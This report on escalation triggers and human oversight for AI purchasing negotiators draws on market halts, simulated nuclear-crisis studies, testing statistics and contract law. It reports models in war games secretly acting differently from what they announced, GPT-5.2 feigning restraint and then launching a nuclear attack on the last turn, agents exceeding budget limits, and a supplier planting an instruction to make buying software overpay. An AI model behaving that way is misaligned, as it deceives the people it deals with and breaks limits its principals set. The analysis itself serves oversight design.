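A trading halt that investors can see coming may speed up the selling it is meant to slow. If an index is down 6% and trading will stop at 7%, an investor who might need cash has a reason to sell at once. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's exchanges gave an example in January 2016, when they introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full-day closure after 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, each time reaching the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days.

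US experience suggests the opposite. In March 2020, falls of 7% halted the market on four days, and the index didn't go on to reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging a system they ran. Neither episode settles the question, because investors had other reasons to sell and we can't observe the same days without halts. But China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US, so a designer who wants both a warning level and a final stop should leave plenty of room between them.

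The five-second pause in 2010 was harder to anticipate because it depended on stop orders that other traders could not see. A company can likewise make its authority limits harder to anticipate by keeping them private.

### Simulated crises between states

In a crisis between states, a deadline can be part of the threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave under such deadlines in a tournament of 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers, sometimes against copies of themselves.

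Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. An accident sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

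Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. Against the other models, the results were:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2, which was restrained when it had plenty of time, became aggressive under a deadline. On Payne's scale, where the first use of nuclear weapons is 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the median of its highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Its opponents had often taken its earlier restraint as a sign that it would hold back again.

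At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and two of GPT-5.2's lesser attacks accidentally escalated to it. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model chose one in about 650 decisions.

The rules of the game partly explain this. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, so a concession normally meant losing territory. In some games, a side that was behind at the deadline lost for good, which made it seem to have little to lose from a desperate gamble on the last turn. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. With only four to eight games per model in each condition, the win rates are very uncertain.

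League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report much calmer results from their own game, in which models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first two versions, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute avoided war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. In the third, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in its free-form moves.

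Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie's *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), is that models learn from public writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. They also argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how human leaders would behave. Both explanations could be true, since an aggressive objective may bring out what a model has learned from aggressive texts.

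A larger study without deadlines found that nuclear use was rare. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions, including 76 scenarios about how far to go in a crisis. In those scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and used them in less than 2%.

Payne's 95% is much higher partly because it counts whole games of about 31 choices each, while the 1.9% counts single answers. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, independently in each choice, about 45% of such games would include it. The remaining difference presumably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way two opponents provoke each other.

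Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A leader with time to ask only once could get an answer that the model would not repeat.

None of these studies tested whether a model would pass the decision to a person. Payne's models acted as the leaders, and Jensen and colleagues did not include asking for more information among the possible answers. The evidence therefore shows what models may do under pressure when they have to decide, but not whether they would ask for help if they could.

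### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

These governments have been less willing to accept a common international rule. In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

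In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

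A promise of human control can be kept without giving the person much time or information. A leader with four minutes and one recommendation is formally in control, much as Cigna's doctors were when they signed refusals in batches. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

Governments also have a reason to want less human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective because, as Schelling reasoned, a threat is more believable if nobody can call it off at the last moment. But a government that automates retaliation risks a nuclear war started by a false alarm.

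### What a company can borrow

The most useful safeguard a company can take from markets is an automatic stop that triggers when activity exceeds a set rate. Suppose the buying software normally accepts 20 contracts an hour, and a faulty update makes it overpay by $500 on each of 2,000 simultaneous negotiations. Each contract could stay within its price limit while the company lost $1 million in an afternoon. If the software had to stop after 60 acceptances in an hour, the company would lose at most $30,000 before somebody looked. A busy day might trigger the stop needlessly, but a manager can restart the software in minutes.

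The stop should also withdraw the software's open offers, or suppliers could still accept them. The company should name the person who receives the alert and give them permission to shut the system down without first finding the cause.

A company can't easily copy the market-wide halt. When an exchange stops trading, it stops both sides at once, and neither can use the pause against the other. If the maintenance buyer stops its software, the supplier's deadline keeps running and the supplier can sell elsewhere. A marketplace that hosts both sides' agents could impose a joint pause, but two companies negotiating directly would have to agree on one beforehand. For example, they could agree that every quote stays open for at least one working day after either side refers it to a person.

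Markets can also measure danger by how far a price has moved from trades in the last few minutes. A one-off maintenance contract has no recent price to compare against, so its triggers have to use rival quotes, past contracts and changes in the wording.

The simulated crises apply least to the maintenance buyer. It can always go to the rival supplier for $65,000, which limits the cost of a failed negotiation, and its situation doesn't reward the more forceful move. But GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is still a reason not to assume that software that bargains sensibly with a week left will do so in the last ten minutes.

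Most companies can also slow down, which traders and national leaders may not be able to do. Very few maintenance contracts need an answer within the hour. A company could tell its suppliers that its software won't accept any escalated quote that expires before the end of the next working day, and make exceptions only for purchases such as transport capacity, where prices change by the hour.

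## How can triggers be tested before and after deployment?

Before a company relies on a trigger, it should measure the trigger's recall, which is the share of needed escalations that it catches, and its precision, which is the share of its escalations that were needed. HIL-BENCH used both measures for coding agents' questions. Recall and precision describe only the trigger, so the company also has to measure how much harm the trigger and the reviewers prevent together.

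Suppose the spare-parts buyer's software handles 10,000 deals, of which 200 are bad and need review. The trigger catches 90% of the bad deals and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Bad deals | Good deals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not escalated | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 escalations, or 27%, were needed. The trigger escalates only a small share of good deals, but good deals outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. If the managers stop 60% of the bad deals they see, they stop 108 of the 200. Of the 92 that go through, the trigger missed 20 and the managers approved 72. The company would therefore gain more from improving the managers' reviews than from improving the trigger. A trigger that caught every bad deal would raise the number stopped to 120, while managers who stopped 80% of the bad deals they saw would raise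 it to 144.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because the trigger is right on 94.9% of deals, while software that never escalated anything would be right on 98%. Costs are more informative. At $40 a review and $400 for each bad deal, the company spends $26,800 to prevent $43,200 of losses, not counting losses from any good deals that the managers refuse.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure software and reviewers as one system. If the software decides a share s of cases alone and gets a share a of them right, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, the whole system's reliability is

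R = s × a + (1 − s) × h

They applied this to 16 AI systems that audited 750 medical cases. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% for the whole system, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review only 29.6%. Escalation depended on each AI's stated confidence, and Sonnet 5's was presumably a better indicator of its mistakes.

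Those figures depend on how often the clinicians are assumed to be right. Chatrath and colleagues suggest stating the weakest reviewer performance at which the system still qualifies. If the spare-parts company wants to stop at least half of its bad deals, its managers must catch at least 56% of those they see (0.5/0.9). The company can check this with planted cases. Managers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would stop about 24 of the 200 bad deals.

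### Counting the deals that nobody examined

A reviewer examines every escalated deal, so precision is fairly easy to measure. Recall is much harder to measure because the 20 bad deals that the trigger missed are among 9,330 that nobody reviewed.

The company can estimate how many of the deals that went through were bad by auditing a random sample of them. If auditors find three bad deals in a sample of 1,000, the best estimate is that 0.3% of the 9,330 deals, or about 28, were bad. The random reviews that deter suppliers can also serve as this audit if the company records their results separately from those of other reviews.

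An audit can find no bad deals even when the trigger has missed some. If a share p of the deals are bad, the chance of finding none in 300 independent checks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none in 300 rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. (For any clean sample of n cases, this limit is roughly 3/n.) A 1% rate among 9,330 deals would mean 93 missed deals. The trigger would then have caught 180 of 273 bad deals, a recall of 66% rather than 90%.

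In the example, the true miss rate is 0.2%, and an audit of 300 deals would find no misses about half the time. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would require auditing about 3,000 deals and finding no misses, which would cost $120,000 at $40 per deal.

These figures assume that auditors notice every bad deal they examine. If they notice only 60%, a clean audit of 300 orders cannot rule out a miss rate of about 1.7%. The checks must also be independent, but 300 orders from ten suppliers are not independent, because one supplier may use the same harmful clause in all of its contracts. Chatrath and colleagues therefore say that a test should treat related cases as a group, and that running the software several times on one case does not create new cases.

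A company can get more from each audit by concentrating on deals where misses are more likely. For example, it could audit one in five of the 1,000 deals that came closest to triggering a review and one in 100 of the other 8,330, for a total of about 283 audits. Each miss in the first group would then count as five, and each miss in the second as 100. The second group still needs auditing because it will usually contain the deals with risky clauses that the software doesn't recognise.

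### Replaying past negotiations

The easiest test is to run the trigger on old cases and see which ones it would have escalated. Chatrath and colleagues point out that this is valid only if the decision to escalate comes after the software has finished its work, because escalating then can't change what the software did. A trigger that checks the maintenance supplier's final contract meets this condition, so the company can try dozens of thresholds on last year's contracts. But if a trigger would have fired at the supplier's second message, a manager might have replied differently and changed the rest of the negotiation. Replaying the case can still show whether the trigger would have fired at that message, but not whether escalating would have led to a better deal.

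The company should choose the threshold using one set of cases and test it once on another. If it adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results, it needs a fresh set for the next test. Chatrath and colleagues approve a rule only if the lower end of the score's confidence range meets the target. If a trigger catches 18 of 20 bad deals, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could be as low as 72% (at one-sided 95% confidence). If it catches 180 of 200, the lower limit is about 86%. When only 2% of deals are bad, the company would have to label about 10,000 to find 200 bad ones.

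Testing many rules also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) corrects for this when it tests combinations of a confidence threshold and a limit on the number of rounds. The chosen rule then meets the experts' quality standard with a stated probability, even if the software's scores are unreliable.

The closest published equivalent to a trigger test in bargaining is an Alibaba study, *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 10,000 real conversations from a second-hand marketplace to build a catalogue of buyers' intentions. A language model then wrote 3,014 test conversations based on real products, and nine models had to pick out the buyer's intention at each turn from 20 options. None scored above about 55% on a combined measure of precision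 and recall. The models correctly identified 83% to 87% of questions about authenticity and other clearly defined queries. They recognised only 16% of inappropriate requests and 4% of proposals for business cooperation, which a seller might want escalated. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study did not test the hand-off itself, because it left conversations that the human seller rejoins for future work.

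The scoring program needs testing as well. When Albayaydh and Zhao audited their own bargaining experiment, they found that the program reading the transcripts had missed some agreements. After they corrected this, the measured success rate of agents bargaining in free conversation rose to about 97%, and most of the apparent advantage of a structured protocol disappeared.

### Simulated counterparties

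A simulated counterparty, unlike a recorded one, can respond to what the software does. Simulation also lets the company create rare events as often as it likes. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) ran 115,125 simulated negotiations between a freight broker's software and trucking companies. The broker's target price suddenly changed by 5% to 40% partway through each one. Their method, in which a formula sets the price and a language model at most writes the wording, never withdrew an offer it had made. The same approach could test a trigger, for instance by adding a mid-year price rise to one contract in 50.

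The freight tests used five scripted types of trucking company. One barely moved from its opening price and walked away in round eight if the broker hadn't offered enough, and another made almost no concessions until after round seven. They negotiated only the price, so none could hide a harmful clause. In another test, language models played the trucking companies and reached agreement more often than the scripted ones. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that their method works against more realistic opponents, but it may also mean that language models are easier to bargain with.

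Evidence from customer service makes that second explanation plausible. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 tasks with a customer-service agent, such as changing a flight. The simulated customers were too cooperative, giving all their information at the start and seldom objecting when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real customers, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

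Many simulations keep the counterparties fixed, so a trigger that passes in testing may fail with a real supplier. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models in a simulated freight market against the same four types of counterparty. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) is more demanding because the same suppliers return over a simulated year, learn from earlier talks and are sometimes fraudulent. A buyer that estimates a supplier's costs from the best price it has had from that supplier can be misled, since a fraudulent supplier may have inflated its lowest price on purpose.

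### From parallel running to full release

Next, the software reads real negotiations without having any authority over them. A buyer handles the maintenance contract as usual, while the software records what it would have offered and when it would have asked a person to decide. The company can then check whether the software would have escalated the cases that the buyer took to a manager. This test is less useful after the software's choices diverge from the buyer's, because the supplier is responding to the buyer's offers.

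Published examples of this stage are scarce. *Harnessing generative AI for smarter supplier negotiations*, by Dugundji, Ayala and colleagues, describes an MIT pilot project that advises procurement staff in negotiations with suppliers, but it does not test when software should ask staff to decide. Anthropic's Project Deal came closer in one respect, because it included three markets whose deals nobody carried out. These showed what different agents would have done, without risk to the participants.

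In a limited release, the software makes real deals, but only a few or only small ones. Walmart started this way, with small suppliers in one country. At this stage a person can review every deal, including those the trigger would have let through, so the company can count missed escalations directly. But a pilot of 1,000 deals would contain only about 20 bad ones, so the uncertainty described earlier would remain. Results from small suppliers may also not apply to large ones, which have more to gain from studying the software.

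After full release, the company has to watch for drift, meaning changes in the deals or the software that make the old test results out of date. Some drift causes a jump in escalations that a purchasing manager would notice within a day. In a robotics simulation, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) set a threshold that should have flagged 10% of a robot's decisions. On a different set of tasks, the same threshold flagged 39%, and the system escalated half of all attempts.

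A drop in recall is easier to overlook. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a threshold that caught 90% of wrong citations in an easy set but only 37% in a harder one. If the spare-parts trigger deteriorated as much, it would catch 74 of the 200 bad deals, and total escalations would fall from 670 to 564. Managers might welcome the lighter workload and conclude that suppliers were behaving better. An audit of 300 unescalated deals would find about four bad ones on average, compared with one or none before.

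Counting how often each trigger fires, as Zhao and Li suggest, would reveal the first kind of drift but could make the second look like an improvement. A company therefore also needs continuing audits. It should repeat its tests whenever it changes the underlying model.

### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new ones, on average, below a chosen level. They work with any score that tends to be higher for riskier deals, even if it is not calibrated. However, a poor score leads to many needless escalations.

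Suppose a company has records of 19 bad deals, and its negotiating software gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100. The two lowest scores are 12 and 20. The company is willing to miss 10% of bad deals. It sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, so the software escalates every deal that scores 20 or more.

If the next bad deal comes from the same process as the previous 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The trigger misses it only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

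With n past cases, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), which here is 5%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) could not guarantee a 1% error rate from a set of 82 programming cases, because 1/83 is about 1.2%. A company with few known bad deals has the same problem.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of needless escalations. If 40% of the 9,800 good deals score 20 or more, the managers will have to review 3,920 of them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) makes a related point about systems that extract facts from documents. If the model's own error rate is above the target, no threshold can meet the target unless the system declines to answer in many cases.

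A limit on the average error rate can hide failures on the terms where errors do the most damage. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in fields such as the recipient of a payment or the text of an email, while an attacker tries to change them. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient, made up about 12% of the total. A 1% limit on errors across all fields therefore allows an error rate of about 8% in those fields if all the errors fall there (1%/0.12). In one test with a 10% overall limit, the overall error rate was 2.9%, yet the system let through every one of these fields that was attacked.

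Rahman and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each type of field, which kept errors in these fields below 1% for all six models they tested. However, the agents got much less done, with a utility score of only 9% to 15%. Passwords and other credentials were too rare in the data for a separate 1% guarantee, so the researchers pooled the rarest types. A purchasing company could similarly set one threshold for delivery dates and another for clauses that change the price, but it may not have enough past examples of the harmful clauses. Until it does, it should send all such clauses to a person.

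### When suppliers react to the threshold

The guarantee depends on new deals coming from the same process as old ones. Suppliers can break this condition by learning what gets through. Suppose they reword their bad deals so that each scores 10 points lower. The five lowest-scoring bad deals in the example would fall below the threshold of 20, so the trigger would miss 5 of 19, or 26%, instead of 10%. The company could lower the threshold to 10 by recalculating it from the new scores, but more good deals would then go to the managers, and the suppliers could reword their contracts again.

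Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, worked out when this cycle can settle down. In their analysis, L measures how strongly the cases change when the decision rule changes. If L is 0.5, a change in the rule leads to a second change half as large, then a third a quarter as large, and so on. Including the original change, the total is 1/(1 − L) times its size, or double. A small error in setting the rule therefore doubles by the time the system settles. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so offsetting the doubling takes four times as much data. At L = 0.9, the error grows tenfold, and the company needs 100 times as much data.

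If 200 labelled bad deals would be enough with passive suppliers, the company would need about 800 at L = 0.5 and 20,000 at L = 0.9. If 2% of deals are bad, finding 20,000 bad ones means labelling a million deals. When L is 1 or more, no useful method can guarantee the target error rate in every such environment. A trigger could always meet the target by escalating every deal, but it would then be useless.

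Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested the theory on credit data with simulated manipulation by applicants. An ordinary conformal method's ranges were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but fell well short as manipulation increased. Their method retrained on the changed data and stayed close to 90%, mostly by giving wider, less informative ranges.

When the reaction is strong, they recommend weakening the reaction before collecting more data. In their model, L is high when manipulation is easy. A supplier can freely reword a clause, but it can't easily alter a rival's quote or the buyer's record of late deliveries. A trigger that relies on such facts is harder for the supplier to manipulate than one that scores the supplier's wording.

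Another repair is to begin with full review and relax it slowly. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate a looser threshold's error rate on current cases, then add one margin for sampling error and another for how people may react to the change. The second margin is larger for bigger steps. Suppose a company wants to miss at most 10% of bad deals, and a looser threshold would miss 5% of the bad deals in its current cases. If each margin is 2 points, the total is 9%, so the company can adopt the threshold, collect new cases and repeat the calculation. It stops when the next safe step is too small to be worthwhile.

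Li and colleagues tested this method on simulated loan applications, which the system either approved automatically or sent to a person. Applicants could make themselves look less risky when that would get them approved. The method kept the error rate within its limit at every step, but the limit was a loose 30%, and the applicants all reacted at once in the same fixed way. A patient supplier could instead behave well until the threshold had loosened. The company also has to guess the largest reaction it will face, and the guarantee no longer holds if that guess is too low.

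Other methods adjust the threshold continually. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does so after each case, even when an adversary chooses the cases and the system gets only partial feedback. But continual adjustment doesn't always work. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a test by Kotte that moved thresholds from one data set to another. A fixed threshold missed its target in 14 of 16 moves, and so did every adaptive version. For a company whose suppliers are looking for gaps, a conformal threshold is a sensible starting point, but the company still needs hard limits and audits.

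### Who decides what should have been escalated?

Calculating recall, precision and conformal thresholds requires a list of past deals that should have gone to a person. Some are easy to label because code can find every price above the authority limit, but a person has to judge whether an unusual clause is harmless.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the preference of the person who delegated the task as the right answer. This works better for choosing a film than for negotiating a maintenance contract, because the buyer may not know what a fair price is. The reviewer who handled the case knows more but would be judging their own decision. Using the eventual outcome avoids both problems, but outcomes depend partly on luck, such as whether the supplier's factory floods, so they can make a sound contract look bad or a reckless one look good.

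A manager who had no part in the deal can review the full contract and any rival quotes without being told whether the software escalated it. The manager says what they would have changed and roughly how much that would have been worth. The deal needed escalation if the expected value of the change exceeded the cost of the review. This definition fits the cost rules used to set thresholds, and it doesn't count a deal as a missed escalation if the manager would have approved it unchanged.

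Managers will still disagree. Suppose two managers label the same 10,000 deals and each marks 200 as needing review, but only 140 deals are on both lists. They agree on 98.8% of all deals, but a trigger that matched the first manager's list perfectly would have only 70% recall and 70% precision when measured against the second's. A trigger that scores 95% against one manager's labels may therefore mostly reflect that manager's habits.

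Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do the same customer-service tasks. They treat the agreement between the groups, 92.7 on their index, as the practical maximum for a simulator, instead of 100. A company can set a target for its trigger the same way, by first having two managers independently label a few hundred deals. Because bad deals are rare, that sample should include plenty of escalated and borderline cases.

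The company should then report results separately for the 140 deals that both managers marked and the 120 that only one did. Missing one of the 140 is clearly an error. The other 120 may point to a gap in the company's rules, for example if nobody has decided whether an automatic renewal clause needs approval. Settling that question would improve both the labels and the software's instructions.

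## What do the law and official guidance require?

Suppose the maintenance buyer's software ignores its $60,000 limit and accepts the supplier's quote of $62,000. The company will usually have to honour the contract, because the supplier saw an acceptance from the company's own system and had no way of knowing about the limit.

A human buyer would create much the same problem. If a company gives someone a purchasing manager's job title and email account, suppliers can generally rely on what that person agrees to, even if it exceeds a limit the company set privately. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The law mostly treats software as a tool rather than a legal agent, but a company is normally responsible for what its tools do.

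### Who has to honour an unwanted deal?

The main statute in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted it. One of its main rules, enacted in Massachusetts as the Legislature's *Section 14*, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. New York is the exception, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, but a federal law, the E-SIGN Act, also recognises contracts that electronic agents make.

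UETA's drafters assumed that software could act only within its preset programming. They expected that programs might one day learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts room to interpret the Act accordingly. A company could therefore argue that an acceptance by its language model was not the company's own. The argument looks weak, because the company chose and deployed the model, but some uncertainty remains. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American arbitration body AAA-ICDR, lists what an agent agreed to, and on whose authority, among the hard questions that disputes will raise.

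UETA also has a rule about errors, but it protects people who deal with someone else's software. Suppose the supplier's sales manager types $26,000 instead of $62,000, and the buyer's software accepts at once. The sales manager can cancel if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, and if they report the error promptly, return anything they received and have not benefited from it. A confirmation screen would remove this right, so the buyer has a reason to add one.

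This rule does not help a buyer whose own software makes the mistake. That buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake, which seldom releases one side from a bad bargain unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), shows how hard that can be to prove. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led automated systems to trade at about 250 times the market price, in favour of a trading firm called B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with B2C2. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew and found no sign that he had set out to exploit a mistake. One judge disagreed and would have asked whether an honest trader, on seeing the prices, would have realised at once that something had gone wrong.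 The majority's test suits software that follows fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, whose programmer cannot foresee what it will write.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws that covers automated negotiators. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing it (UNCITRAL, 2025). An unexpected outcome does not by itself change the attribution.

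Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, adds an exception. The other side cannot rely on an action if two conditions both hold:

1. The party using the software could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

The exception can cover programming errors and third-party interference as well as surprising model output. But UNCITRAL explains that, by default, a business using automated software bears the risk of what the software produces.

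A company can also owe damages for wrong information from its software, even when the software has not made an agreement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

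The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on, so the tribunal did not decide when a chatbot can form a contract. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning could extend to negotiation. If the maintenance buyer's software wrongly tells the supplier that the company has approved a second year, and the supplier therefore hires a technician, the company might have to compensate the supplier even though nobody signed anything. A check for binding language could miss that message because the message reports an approval rather than promising anything.

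### What is a hidden authority limit worth?

A limit the supplier cannot see gives the company little legal protection. The table shows how Article 8's two conditions apply to the maintenance contract in a country that has adopted them.

| What happened | Could the company have expected it? | Did the supplier have reason to know? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software accepts $62,000 and the supplier knows of no limit | Arguably, since models sometimes break their limits | No | The company must honour the deal |
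| The same, but the company had told the supplier about the $60,000 limit | Arguably | Yes | Uncertain |
| The supplier plants an instruction that makes the software accept $90,000 | Probably not | Yes | The supplier cannot rely on the deal |
| The software accepts $59,500 with the clause on mid-year price rises | Yes | Probably not | The company must honour the deal |

In the second case, the better a company understands its software's weaknesses, the harder it may be to call a broken limit unexpected. In the experiments described earlier, some models exceeded a stated budget in more than 5% of negotiations. Those results could count against a company that used such a model without an outside check.

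*Moffatt* suggests that putting the limit where the other side could find it may not be enough either. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. A court might expect more care from a commercial supplier than from a bereaved passenger, but a company would be unwise to rely on that.

Telling the supplier about the limit would help legally but weaken the company's bargaining position. A company can avoid this conflict by disclosing the approval rule without the figure. For example, it could tell every supplier at the start that its software can discuss terms but no contract exists until the company issues a numbered purchase order. The supplier then knows that a chat message is not an acceptance, without learning about the $60,000. But the company has to follow its own rule. If it regularly pays for work that suppliers began after a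 chat message, a court may decide that it has given up the rule.

Two companies that negotiate often could instead write the rule into a framework contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains such terms, drafted for a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet approved the draft. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": actions outside limits stated in the contract, actions that the parties could not reasonably expect, and actions that depart from settings the user has chosen in accordance with the contract. The last definition could protect a hidden limit, because the benchmark is the user's own setting.

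The draft also gives several options for handling an unexpected outcome. Under one, the outcome does not bind the company. Under another, the company must promptly notify the supplier, and the deal stands if it doesn't. The notice option seems fairer because the supplier soon learns whether it has a contract.

Either version could still be abused. If a rival cuts its price to $57,000 the day after the software accepts $62,000, the company has a motive to claim that its limit was always $60,000. A signed and dated record, made before the talks and held by a third party, would prove the limit without revealing it in advance. Even then, the company would still be bound by the $59,500 contract unless its settings also ruled out price rises.

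The EU has not yet finished its own model terms. According to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group that began work in July 2026 is helping to draft them, along with advice on choosing a system, with public webinars on 9 and 10 December.

### When must a person take part?

No general rule requires a person to approve an automated contract. The laws that do require human involvement mostly protect individuals from automated decisions about them, so they rarely apply when companies bargain with each other.

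The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

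The maintenance supplier could not use Article 22 if it is a company, though a self-employed technician might. The software developer in GAIA's hiring example has a stronger case. If the software rejected the developer for asking for $105,000 and no person took part, Article 22 would probably cover the decision, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

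A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the result without considering it. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to scores in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither firm would have to explain the score, because the bank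 would not know how it was calculated and the agency would say it had not made a decision.

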